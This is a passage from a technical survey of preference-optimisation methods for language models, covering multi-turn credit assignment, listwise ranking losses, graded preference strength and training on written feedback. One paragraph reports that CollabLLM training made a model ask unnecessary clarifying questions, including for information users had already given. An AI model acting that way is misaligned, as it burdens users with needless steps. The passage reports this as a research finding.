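Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the cancellation can survive many steps. They treated each token as a separate action and wrote the total reward of an answer as the value of its starting point plus the sum of the log-probability gains. If both answers start in the same place, the starting value cancels. Their derivation assumes that each action completely determines the next state, which is true within a reply, where the model just adds a token to the text. It isn't true when a user responds. Extending their equation to a conversation with an unpredictable user gives

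$$\sum_t r_t = V(h_1) + \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} + \sum_t \Big(V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for reply $t$, and $V(h)$ is the reward, less the penalty for drifting from the reference model, that the best policy can expect from history $h$ onward. The expectation is over the messages the user might have sent. The last sum measures luck: how much better or worse the user's actual messages made the situation than the model could have expected. It generally differs between the two conversations, and the DPO loss ignores it. If one user happens to mention the wheelchair unprompted, the model's preceding reply gets credit for the user's helpfulness. Ma and colleagues raise the same concern about their data, where a conversation may score higher because the other speaker behaved differently.

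Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, tried to solve the cancellation problem with a loss called DMPO. They penalize changes in how often the model visits each combination of history and reply, instead of changes in the replies alone. This gives a single constant $Z$ for all histories. They divide each conversation's score by a factor that depends on its length, so that $Z$ cancels even when the two conversations differ in length. They concede that no loss can optimize the original objective exactly in every changing environment and call theirs a good approximation.

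DMPO also gives earlier replies more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights in a three-reply conversation are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. That would help in the Rome example, where the first reply made the difference. It would hurt if the model had asked a good question and then ruined the final plan, because the weights depend on a reply's position, not on what the annotator noticed.

### Finding the reply that went wrong

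Ma and colleagues designed SDPO to find the important part of each conversation before training on it. GPT-4o reads a failed conversation and identifies the reply that caused the failure. The model being trained then generates five new versions of the conversation from that reply onward. If the best one scores higher than the original, GPT-4o selects the stretch that made it better. SDPO pairs this with a stretch of equal length from the failed conversation and applies the DPO loss to only those two stretches. In the guess-first conversation, the new versions would replace the guess and everything after it.

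Equal lengths also make the constant $Z$ cancel, which Ma and colleagues consider more rigorous than DMPO's length correction. But they start from the same formula for the best policy as Shi and colleagues, so the same doubt about whether a model can reach that policy applies to SDPO.

SOTOPIA is a benchmark of simulated negotiations and other social situations. When talking to GPT-4o on it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 7.80 out of 10 for achieving its goals after single-turn DPO, 8.00 after DMPO and 8.13 after SDPO. When it talked to a copy of itself, the scores were 7.95, 8.28 and 8.56. Whole-conversation training didn't help everywhere. With GPT-4o-mini as the partner, single-turn DPO led to better relationships than DMPO (2.70 against 2.54 on a scale from −5 to 5), and SDPO was about level with single-turn DPO at 2.71.

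### Trying both replies and seeing what happens

Gao and colleagues avoid having to find the faulty reply. Their method, REFUEL, works in four steps:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen point.
2. From that point, the model writes two different replies and continues each conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores the two complete conversations.
4. Training adjusts the probabilities of the two replies at the branching point to match the difference in final scores.

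The last step minimizes

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid h)}\Big] - \big[R - R'\big]\Big)^2$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies after history $h$, $R$ and $R'$ are the final scores, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If the question leads to a score of 0.9, the guess leads to 0.6 and $\eta$ is 1, the target is a 0.3 rise in the question's log-probability relative to the guess's. Everything before the branch is the same, so the difference in scores comes from the two replies and what followed them. One pair of continuations is a noisy measurement, because the user or the model might have done something else later, but the noise averages out over many pairs.

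Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each trained model with the original. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

| Training | Reply 1 | Reply 3 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last replies of existing conversations | 51.2 | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| DPO on the last replies of the model's own conversations | 56.8 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
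| DPO on any reply, with histories from existing conversations and scores from the end | 57.4 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 |

REFUEL was slightly worse than two of the DPO versions on the first reply and clearly better on later ones. Training on the model's own conversations seems to matter about as much as scoring earlier replies by their results, since DPO with either change alone did much worse than REFUEL. With 500 test prompts, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

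*CollabLLM* also scores a reply by simulating what comes next. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal, and the reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that follow it. That score combines task success, a penalty for long conversations and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. None of the three covers the user's interests after the conversation ends. Wu and colleagues found that looking two rounds ahead balanced results and cost well. They used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO, or as rewards for reinforcement learning.

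In the best-known test of this approach, 201 people wrote documents with the trained model, *CollabLLM*, the original Llama 3.1 8B, or a version instructed to ask questions. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with *CollabLLM* than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Users of the original model also grew less satisfied between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of *CollabLLM* rose.

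The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 52.8% of the time, up from 16.3%. But on questions that were already clear, it answered directly only 72.3% of the time, down from 90.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. The reward for interactivity may be partly responsible, since asking a question can raise the interactivity rating even when the answer adds little.

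### Estimating the value of each reply

A critic is a model that estimates how well a partial conversation will end. The change in its estimate over one exchange can serve as credit for the model's reply. The table shows invented estimates for the Rome conversations. Each number is the chance that an annotator will prefer that conversation to another by the same model.

| Reply | Question first | Credit | Guess first | Credit |
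|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 → 0.80 | +0.30 | 0.50 → 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Second | 0.80 → 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.20 → 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Third | 0.85 → 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.35 → 0.40 | +0.05 |

The question gets most of the credit. The corrected plan in the losing conversation also gets positive credit, whereas whole-conversation DPO would have made that plan less likely.

Lang and colleagues combined a critic of this kind with annotation of whole conversations. In their algorithm, MTPO, the current model holds two conversations from the same starting point. A preference model compares the finished conversations, and the critic divides the credit among the individual replies. They tested it in a simulated classroom, where one small language model taught another and Google's Gemini Ultra chose the better lesson. At 770 million parameters, the best version of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF in 72.3% of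 comparisons. A simpler multi-turn version of RLHF won only 54.8% at that size, but 82% at 3 billion parameters.

In the same experiments, Lang and colleagues trained one single-turn model on judgments of how each reply would affect the conversation, and another on judgments made after playing both conversations out to the end. Despite its more careful labels, the second model won just 48.5% of comparisons with the first, as scored by a smaller judge. They suggest that these labels go out of date because they depend on how the old model would have continued the conversation.

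During training, Zhou and colleagues' critic receives the correct program, which the model itself doesn't see, along with the conversation. The critic is trained on pairs of whole conversations, and its score for a conversation is the sum of its scores for the replies. Once trained, it ranks 16 possible replies at each point. SWEET-RL takes one from the top half and one from the bottom half and trains the model on them with DPO. The final training data consists of ordinary preference pairs with shared histories. These pairs are useful because the critic has the solution and can identify when a question is about a missing detail.

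On the Python tasks, Llama 3.1 8B solved 34.4% after whole-conversation DPO and 40.4% after SWEET-RL, the same as GPT-4o. When the critic had no access to the correct program, the model solved only 31.2%, worse than with no critic. SWEET-RL also did worse than DPO when Zhou and colleagues trained on only 3,000 conversations. A critic therefore doesn't guarantee better training, and few everyday conversations, such as planning a day in Rome, come with a correct answer.

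Work from 2026 extended critics to longer tasks. *CAPO* estimates a value before each action, such as a search or a purchase step, and gives all the tokens in that action the same credit. Wang and colleagues report that CAPO consistently beat standard reinforcement-learning methods on question answering with several searches, academic paper search, household tasks in a text world, and online shopping. Their comparison also shows that a critic alone doesn't guarantee better results. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the older critic-based method PPO, which assigns credit token by token, did slightly better than GRPO on HotpotQA (38.0% against 36.8%) but worse on familiar household tasks (67.1% against 73.6%). GiGPO, which has no critic but compares actions taken in similar situations, reached 40.9% on HotpotQA. A program can score the outcomes of these tasks, so the results are only indirect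 evidence about conversations where people disagree on what went well.

The evidence from customer service is weaker. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization*, trained one model to choose a strategy for each turn and another to write the replies. Their measure of success, which they devised themselves, rose from 0.858 with PPO to 0.924 on a shopping dataset, but only from 0.750 to 0.754 on the public MultiWOZ dataset. They also rewarded the strategy model for matching a teacher's list of strategies rather than for satisfying customers.

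### How much one label can teach

A defender of whole-conversation DPO could argue that the missing turn labels don't matter much. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) interpret a trained language model as a set of values for individual tokens, and argue that DPO therefore does some credit assignment despite receiving a single label. If questions appear in many winning conversations, and good and bad lunch suggestions each appear equally often in winning and losing ones, the updates that make questions more likely add up, while the updates to lunch suggestions mostly cancel.

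This derivation is a good argument against the claim that one label can't teach a model which turn mattered, but it doesn't show that the learning is efficient. For a single pair, gains of 6, 1 and 1 from the question and the two later replies produce the same loss as gains of 1, 1 and 6. Only other conversations, with different combinations of good and bad replies, can distinguish the two explanations. Longer conversations have more of these combinations, whereas an annotator who knew which turn mattered could have pointed to the question in a second. The derivation also doesn't account for how unpredictable users are.

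Collecting labels for each turn would be expensive, however. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 per conversation, which took 28 minutes on average. At that rate, judging ten replies by having people continue from two alternatives each time could cost up to $200 for one conversation. This expense helps explain why SDPO uses GPT-4o to find the mistake and why REFUEL and *CollabLLM* use simulated users.

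A model trained with simulated users can learn to exploit anything unrealistic about them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) warn in *DIAL* that a model can do well with poor simulations and badly with real people. They work on a mental health chatbot, and found that general-purpose models playing its users didn't show some of the negative and resistant behavior of real ones. A simulated user who always answers politely would make clarifying questions look better than they are, since a real user might ignore the question or leave.

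Their remedy applies turn-level credit to the simulated user. After each user message, a second model estimates how likely the user is to be real, and the change in that estimate becomes the message's score. DIAL generates eight alternatives for each of the two least realistic messages and trains the simulator with DPO on the resulting pairs. After three rounds, the second model was much less accurate at telling simulated users from real ones, and the chatbot's failure rates with the best simulator correlated strongly with its failure rates in practice. The training used up to 160,000 real sessions, which a company with a popular chatbot may have but most researchers don't.

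## Rankings and strength of preference

Annotators can often rank several replies and say how strongly they prefer one to another, but a preference pair records only which of two replies they prefer. Suppose a model has been told that the father uses a wheelchair and writes four plans for the day in Rome. Plan A is step-free and includes lunch, plan B is step-free but has no lunch stop, plan C includes one long staircase, and plan D has stairs everywhere. An annotator could rank them A, B, C, D, and could add that B is far better than C, since the father can't follow plan C at all, while A is only a little better than B.

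There are 24 ways to order four answers, so a full ranking carries $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6, bits of information if all orders are equally likely beforehand, and less otherwise. Ranking the answers A, B, C, D implies six pairwise preferences: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. A dataset that records only one of these pairs keeps at most one bit.

### The probability of a ranking

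The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ y_{(K)} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_{(j)})}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $y_{(i)}$ is the answer in place $i$. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

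Suppose the values of $e^r$ for plans A to D are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The annotator puts A first with probability 4/10, then picks B from the remaining three with probability 3/6, then C over D with probability 2/3. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.13 for the whole ranking, compared with about 0.04 if all 24 rankings were equally likely. The reverse order has a probability of less than 0.01.

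The model assumes that the odds of picking A over B don't depend on which other answers are in the list. It also treats every choice as equally reliable, although an annotator may pick the best answer carefully and then rush through ranking the others.

The listwise form of DPO replaces each score with the implicit score $s_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y_{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{s_\theta(x,y_{(j)})}}\right]$$

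The mathematics of DPO also works for rankings of more than two answers. All the answers share a prompt, so the constant $Z(x)$ cancels at every step, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. The original DPO paper already sketched this version in an appendix, according to *Follow the Winners* (2026).

The table shows how strongly each kind of training raises or lowers the four scores if the current implicit scores are the logarithms of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

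| Training data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst answer only | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| All six pairs, added together | +0.96 | +0.22 | −0.40 | −0.78 |
| The ranking, with Plackett-Luce | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |

Only the pattern in each row matters, since developers can change the overall step size. Training on all six pairs pushes each answer in the same direction as training on the ranking. Training on a single pair doesn't directly push B or C, so the model doesn't learn that a step-free plan without lunch beats a plan with a staircase. Most of the information loss comes from discarding answers, and much less from splitting a ranking into pairs. This fits Pukdee and colleagues' finding that a model can learn scores from less data when the comparisons connect the answers well.

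### Why InstructGPT kept the pairs together

OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, one of the best-known early RLHF projects, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To collect comparisons faster, they asked each annotator to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

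The first approach was to shuffle all the pairs into one dataset, as if each were a separate judgment. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new judgments worse. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same text for eight separate updates.

They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. The reward model then scored each answer only once, so a nine-answer ranking took nine calculations instead of 36. It also stopped overfitting and predicted held-out judgments much better.

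InstructGPT therefore collected rankings but still used the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers who split rankings into pairs, as NeMo RL's two-answer limit requires, could run into the original problem if their software shuffles the pairs. The finding comes from one 6-billion-parameter reward model, so DPO may be more or less sensitive to the problem.

### Does listwise training beat pairwise training?

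The cleanest recent comparison comes from Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They collected five answers to each prompt from models of different abilities and had a reward model rank them. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with ordinary DPO on pairs and with the Plackett-Luce version on whole rankings. Both methods took the same number of training steps. DPO processed ten pairs, the number in a five-way ranking, for every ranking the Plackett-Luce version processed.

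The table gives the rank correlation between the reward model's ranking of the five answers and their ranking by the trained model's length-adjusted probabilities. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
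| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO (total variation) | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |

Plackett-Luce slightly outperformed pairs at every model size, though the difference for the middle model is within the noise. The larger gains came from f-RPO, Haldar and colleagues' method. It raises the scores of higher-ranked answers and lowers those of lower-ranked ones, giving more weight to answers that are far apart in the ranking. It also uses a different loss function, so its advantage over DPO doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

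A model that learns to rank answers more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones. GPT-4.1 mini compared answers from trained and untrained versions of Llama 8B. The version trained with Plackett-Luce DPO won only 48.6% of the time, no better than the untrained model, while the version trained with the total-variation form of f-RPO won 55.3%. Haldar and colleagues didn't report a win rate for pairwise DPO.

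In *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models wrote eight answers to each problem. DPO trained on only the best and the worst, discarding the other six. PRO used the Plackett-Luce loss on all eight, and LiPO used another listwise loss. GraphDPO, the paper's own method, compared each answer with all the strictly worse ones. The table gives the percentage of math problems solved on GSM8K and MATH-500, and the test pass rate on APPS, a set of programming problems.

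| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst answer | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| GraphDPO, without reference solutions | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

PRO did better than DPO on GSM8K but about the same on the other tests, even though it used four times as many answers. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of a wider gain to PRO's strict ranking. A math answer in these tests is either right or wrong, so if five of the eight answers are right, PRO has to put those five in an arbitrary order and learn from it, whereas GraphDPO leaves them unordered.

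GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K with two answers per problem, 92.0% with four and 92.4% with eight, so adding answers helped less after four. Other researchers are also moving away from strict rankings. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes one method that compares a set of chosen answers with a set of rejected ones, and another that allows several answers at each level of preference.

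None of these experiments used human rankings. Haldar and colleagues also removed every prompt where the reward model gave two neighboring answers nearly equal scores. People would probably rank those answers least consistently, so human rankings might help less than the results suggest.

### GRPO uses groups but needs scores

GRPO also learns from groups of answers. Like other group-based reinforcement learning methods, it uses numerical scores, while listwise preference methods such as LiPO learn from the order of the answers (*Listwise Policy Optimization*, 2026).

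Scores can show how far apart the answers are. Suppose the four Rome plans score 10, 9, 2 and 1. Their GRPO advantages are about 1.12, 0.87, −0.87 and −1.12, so training treats A and B almost alike and pushes hard against C. If they scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, the advantages would be about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The Plackett-Luce loss would be the same in both cases because the ranking is the same.

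GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which removes the overall size of the differences. Scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same advantages as 4, 3, 2 and 1. With only two answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the scores are equal, so they contain no more information about strength of preference than a preference pair does.

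### Recording how much better

Pairwise comparisons and rankings show which response an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. A ranking of responses A, B and C doesn't show whether the difference between B and C matters more than the difference between A and B. Annotators can record the strength of each preference by grading each comparison, and a small change to the loss lets the reward model use the grades.

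For Llama 2 (2023), Meta asked annotators whether the chosen answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or they were unsure). The reward model's loss included a margin $m$ that depended on the grade:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)\big]$$

In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the other grades. For the earlier pair, with a score gap of 0.8, the slope is 0.31 with no margin and 0.90 with a margin of 3, so the margin makes training push the scores apart almost three times as hard. The slope falls back to 0.31 only when the gap reaches 3.8.

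Meta found that the margin made the reward model slightly more accurate, mainly on pairs where one answer was clearly better. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) records the strength of each preference as 1, 2 or 3, from slightly better to much better. NVIDIA's researchers compared the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, a margin loss and a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength. The scaled loss worked best.

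The scaled loss effectively counts a strong preference as more than one vote. If one annotator finds answer 1 much better and another finds answer 2 slightly better, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. The scaled loss is lowest when answer 1 has a 75% chance, as if three people had voted for it and one against. This is a reasonable compromise if both annotators mean the same thing by "much better". If the first annotator chooses "much better" for every comparison, that person's preferences influence the model too much.

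### Five points, three points or two

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how finely people should grade answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. One question was whether an answer was toxic, with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

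They made two coarser versions of the toxicity ratings. The three-point version merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". The binary version also dropped every neutral rating. They used DPO to train seven models on each version, and GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Average change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
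| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Binary, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the binary one, but part of that difference may come from the binary version having fewer ratings. The three-point version, which kept the neutral ratings, trailed the five-point version by only 0.017, compared with 0.044 for the binary version. Ali and colleagues call the smaller gap marginal.

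Nobody in this experiment answered a two-option question. People who chose "neutral" might have picked a side if forced to, and those choices might have been useful or noise. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that converted ratings may not keep their original meaning and recommend collecting each scale directly.

The experiment also didn't include strength of preference in the loss, since DPO received a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer with no margin. A finer scale could still help because it distinguishes "disagree" from "strongly disagree", so it can turn two acceptable answers into a pair. The experiment's result is therefore evidence for asking finer questions, even if the final records are ordinary preference pairs.

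To use GRPO, Ali and colleagues had to convert the verbal ratings into numbers. For toxicity, "strongly disagree" earned a reward of 1.0, "disagree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "agree" 0.2 and "strongly agree" 0. The researchers, not the participants, thus decided that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" was worth one and a half times the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree".

### When binary labels do better

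More detail can also make a ranking worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) proved in *When Less Is More* that, under certain conditions, discarding the strength of each preference leads to fewer mistakes.

In one model, the true difference between two items determines how likely each is to win a comparison. Once there is a winner, the stated strength of preference is random and doesn't depend on the true difference, so people in the model say "much better" as often about close calls as about obvious ones.

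Suppose answer A is better and wins 60% of comparisons. Whichever answer wins, the annotator gives a strength of 1 half the time and 3 the other half. We could try to identify the better answer by counting A's wins and losses, or by adding up the strengths, with losses as negative numbers. After 100 comparisons, a standard approximation gives about a 2.1% chance that the count favors the wrong answer and a 3.4% chance that the sum does. The strengths add noise because a few emphatic votes for the worse answer can outweigh a larger number of mild votes for the better one.

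The proof has four conditions:

- The ranking comes from adding up results, which Xu and colleagues call the counting method.
- Annotators can't declare a tie.
- There are enough comparisons. The proof guarantees an advantage for binary labels only above some number, which depends on the data.
- Stated strength is unrelated to the true difference, apart from showing who won.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They turned each user's ratings into comparisons between popular films, used 70% of the comparisons to decide which film in each pair was better, and predicted the other 30%. Binary labels gave more accurate predictions, especially for pairs with many comparisons. However, they scored the predictions only on which film each person preferred, which favors a method that finds the majority's choice even if the minority cared much more.

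Preference datasets for language models usually have only one or a few judgments for each pair of answers, whereas MovieLens has many comparisons of the same two films. A reward model also learns from similar answers to other prompts, so it does more than count wins.

Binary labels make more sense than grades of preference strength when many people judge the same few items, only the order matters, and the grades mostly reflect personal habits. The last of these conditions probably fails for careful annotators. Llama 2's reward model matched annotators' choices on about 80% of the pairs they marked "significantly better" but only about 55% of those they marked "negligibly better". Random grades should have produced similar figures. Grades are more useful when each pair gets few judgments and the grades follow real differences in quality.

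A developer can test this before choosing a format by having several people grade the same small sample of pairs independently, then checking whether the pairs that one person grades "much better" also get more agreement from the others. If they don't, the grades are mostly noise, and a margin based on them could make the reward model worse.

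## Reasons and written feedback

Suppose a user asks whether the Colosseum has a lift for wheelchair users. Answer A correctly says yes, in one sentence. Answer B praises the question, runs to three paragraphs and says there is no lift. Three annotators choose A: one because B is wrong, one because A is short, and one because B's flattery is annoying. The resulting preference pairs are identical, and they would still be identical if each annotator had also rated A "much better".

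A very simple reward model might score each answer in these pairs as $w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 t$, where $a$, $b$ and $t$ are 1 if the answer is accurate, brief and free of flattery, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The gap in score between A and B is $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, so the loss has the same slope for each weight, and training that starts with all three at zero raises them equally. If the trained model then scores a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one, neither of them flattering, the gap is $w_1 - w_2 = 0$. It rates them as equally good, although the annotator who noticed the mistake would prefer the correct one.

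Other pairs can fix this if they include long, accurate answers that beat short, wrong ones. But if accuracy and brevity nearly always go together in the data, the model can't separate them. A real network also has to learn the features, and length is probably easier to detect than a factual error.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and found that preference models' choices differed from those of most people in 39.4% of the tests. In the data behind widely used reward models, these features appeared at noticeably different rates in chosen and rejected answers.

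An annotator who wrote "B is wrong about the lift" would have removed the doubt. Developers can train on comments like this in four main ways.

| Use of the text | What goes in | What training computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | A prompt, a first answer and feedback | Revised answers, then ordinary fine-tuning on the best one | A model that writes the better answer straight away |
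| Critique before scoring | A prompt and two answers, sometimes with a human critique | A written critique and a verdict, with a reward for agreeing with people | A reward model |
| Rationale in preference training | A preference pair and a reason | The DPO loss plus a loss for predicting the reason | A model that answers prompts |
| Self-distillation | A prompt, the model's own answer and feedback | How the feedback changes the probability of each token | A model that no longer needs the feedback |

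### Revising the answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) used written feedback to train GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a model wrote a summary and an annotator described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions using the feedback, and a language model picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rev}} \mid x)$, where $x$ is the post and $y_{\text{rev}}$ is the revision. The feedback and the first summary don't appear in this loss, so the trained model can work from the post alone.

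The table shows how often evaluators preferred each system's summary to one written by a person.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, keeping the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The revisions were worth four points more than the unrevised summaries. The jump in the last row came from using a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons to pick the best summary. Using that reward model to choose among 64 summaries from the original model beat every fine-tuned model that wrote only one. Comparisons were therefore very useful here, although generating 64 summaries for every post takes a lot of compute.

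Feedback improved the revisions less than one might expect. Evaluators preferred the model's revised summaries 59.4% of the time when it revised without feedback and 63.9% of the time when it had feedback. The share of revisions that fixed the main shortcoming rose more, from 30.8% without feedback to 49.6% with it. Evaluators also tended to favor longer revisions. They preferred the longest revision to a random one 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the revision picked for following the feedback.

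*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) still uses this idea. A model answers, receives a critique and tries again, and training then makes its first attempts more like its second ones.

NVIDIA collected far more feedback for general questions. Besides the preference data described earlier, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, gathered written feedback on 81,642 answers and human edits of 14,461. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries took part. The team trained one model to write feedback and another to edit answers, and ran both on each user prompt. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger Nemotron model's from 85.0 to 87.0.

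An editor trained to work without feedback brought the Nemotron model to 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for a similar editor that received feedback. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, the editor without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Feedback may therefore improve answers to hard questions and worsen answers to easy ones, though the gap on Arena Hard is only slightly larger than the margin of error on each score.

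In a further experiment, Wang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 22,000 edited answers. Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard rose from 62.4 to 88.8, with no feedback or edits during the test. But Nemotron, which already scored 85.0, had written the first drafts of the edited answers, and it gained only 3.4 points from the same training. Most of Llama's improvement may therefore have come from imitating a better model.

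### Reward models that write a critique first

A generative reward model reads two answers, writes a critique and then picks a winner. Developers often train it with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the annotator's choice and 0 if it doesn't. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a model that writes useless critiques can still be right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces the critique along with the verdict.

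*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model wrote in its critique that both were factually correct, and it chose A for its structure. According to the human critique, B contained historical errors. Because the model's verdict was right, its critique would have earned the full reward despite missing the errors.

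In tests on HelpSteer3, models often reached correct verdicts but gave flawed critiques. The critiques were flawed for about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a small specialized reward model. A critique counted as flawed if its main arguments overlapped too little with the human critique, so some of these critiques may have given a good reason that the annotator didn't mention.

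Their remedy, RM-NLHF, gives a bonus when the verdict is right and the critique resembles the human one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, and training on bare labels for the rest, did worse than using bare labels throughout. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques.

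*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives each method's average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO on labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

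RM-NLHF was no better than labels alone once both used the same data, and imitating critiques was worse. EnGRICH, which gained about three points, trains a helper model on the human critiques to list the items that a good critique of each pair should cover. The helper marks each item as covered, missing or misstated. These marks determine a bonus, and they guide another try when all the reward model's attempts name the wrong winner. For the lift question, one item would be that B gets the facts wrong, which a critique that only praised A's brevity would miss.

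The helper has to keep learning alongside the reward model. When Li and colleagues froze it after its initial training on human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7, slightly below the average from training on labels alone. The human critiques were a useful starting point, but much of the benefit came from the training that followed.

Better critiques also led to better answers. Li and colleagues used their reward models to train another language model, which initially scored 15.2 on a newer version of Arena Hard. Training raised its score to 21.4 with EnGRICH and to 19.2 with the label-only reward model.

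### Adding the reason to the DPO loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a rationale $z$ to each preference pair and trained the model to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)\big]$$

The first part of the loss compares the two answers as usual. The second trains the model to write the given reason when shown the prompt, both answers and the verdict. The weight $\gamma$ on this second part matters because its loss can be much larger. If a rationale has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, its loss is about 35, compared with 0.37 for the example pair with a score gap of 0.8. Unless the code averages over tokens, a large $\gamma$ would train the model mostly to write explanations.

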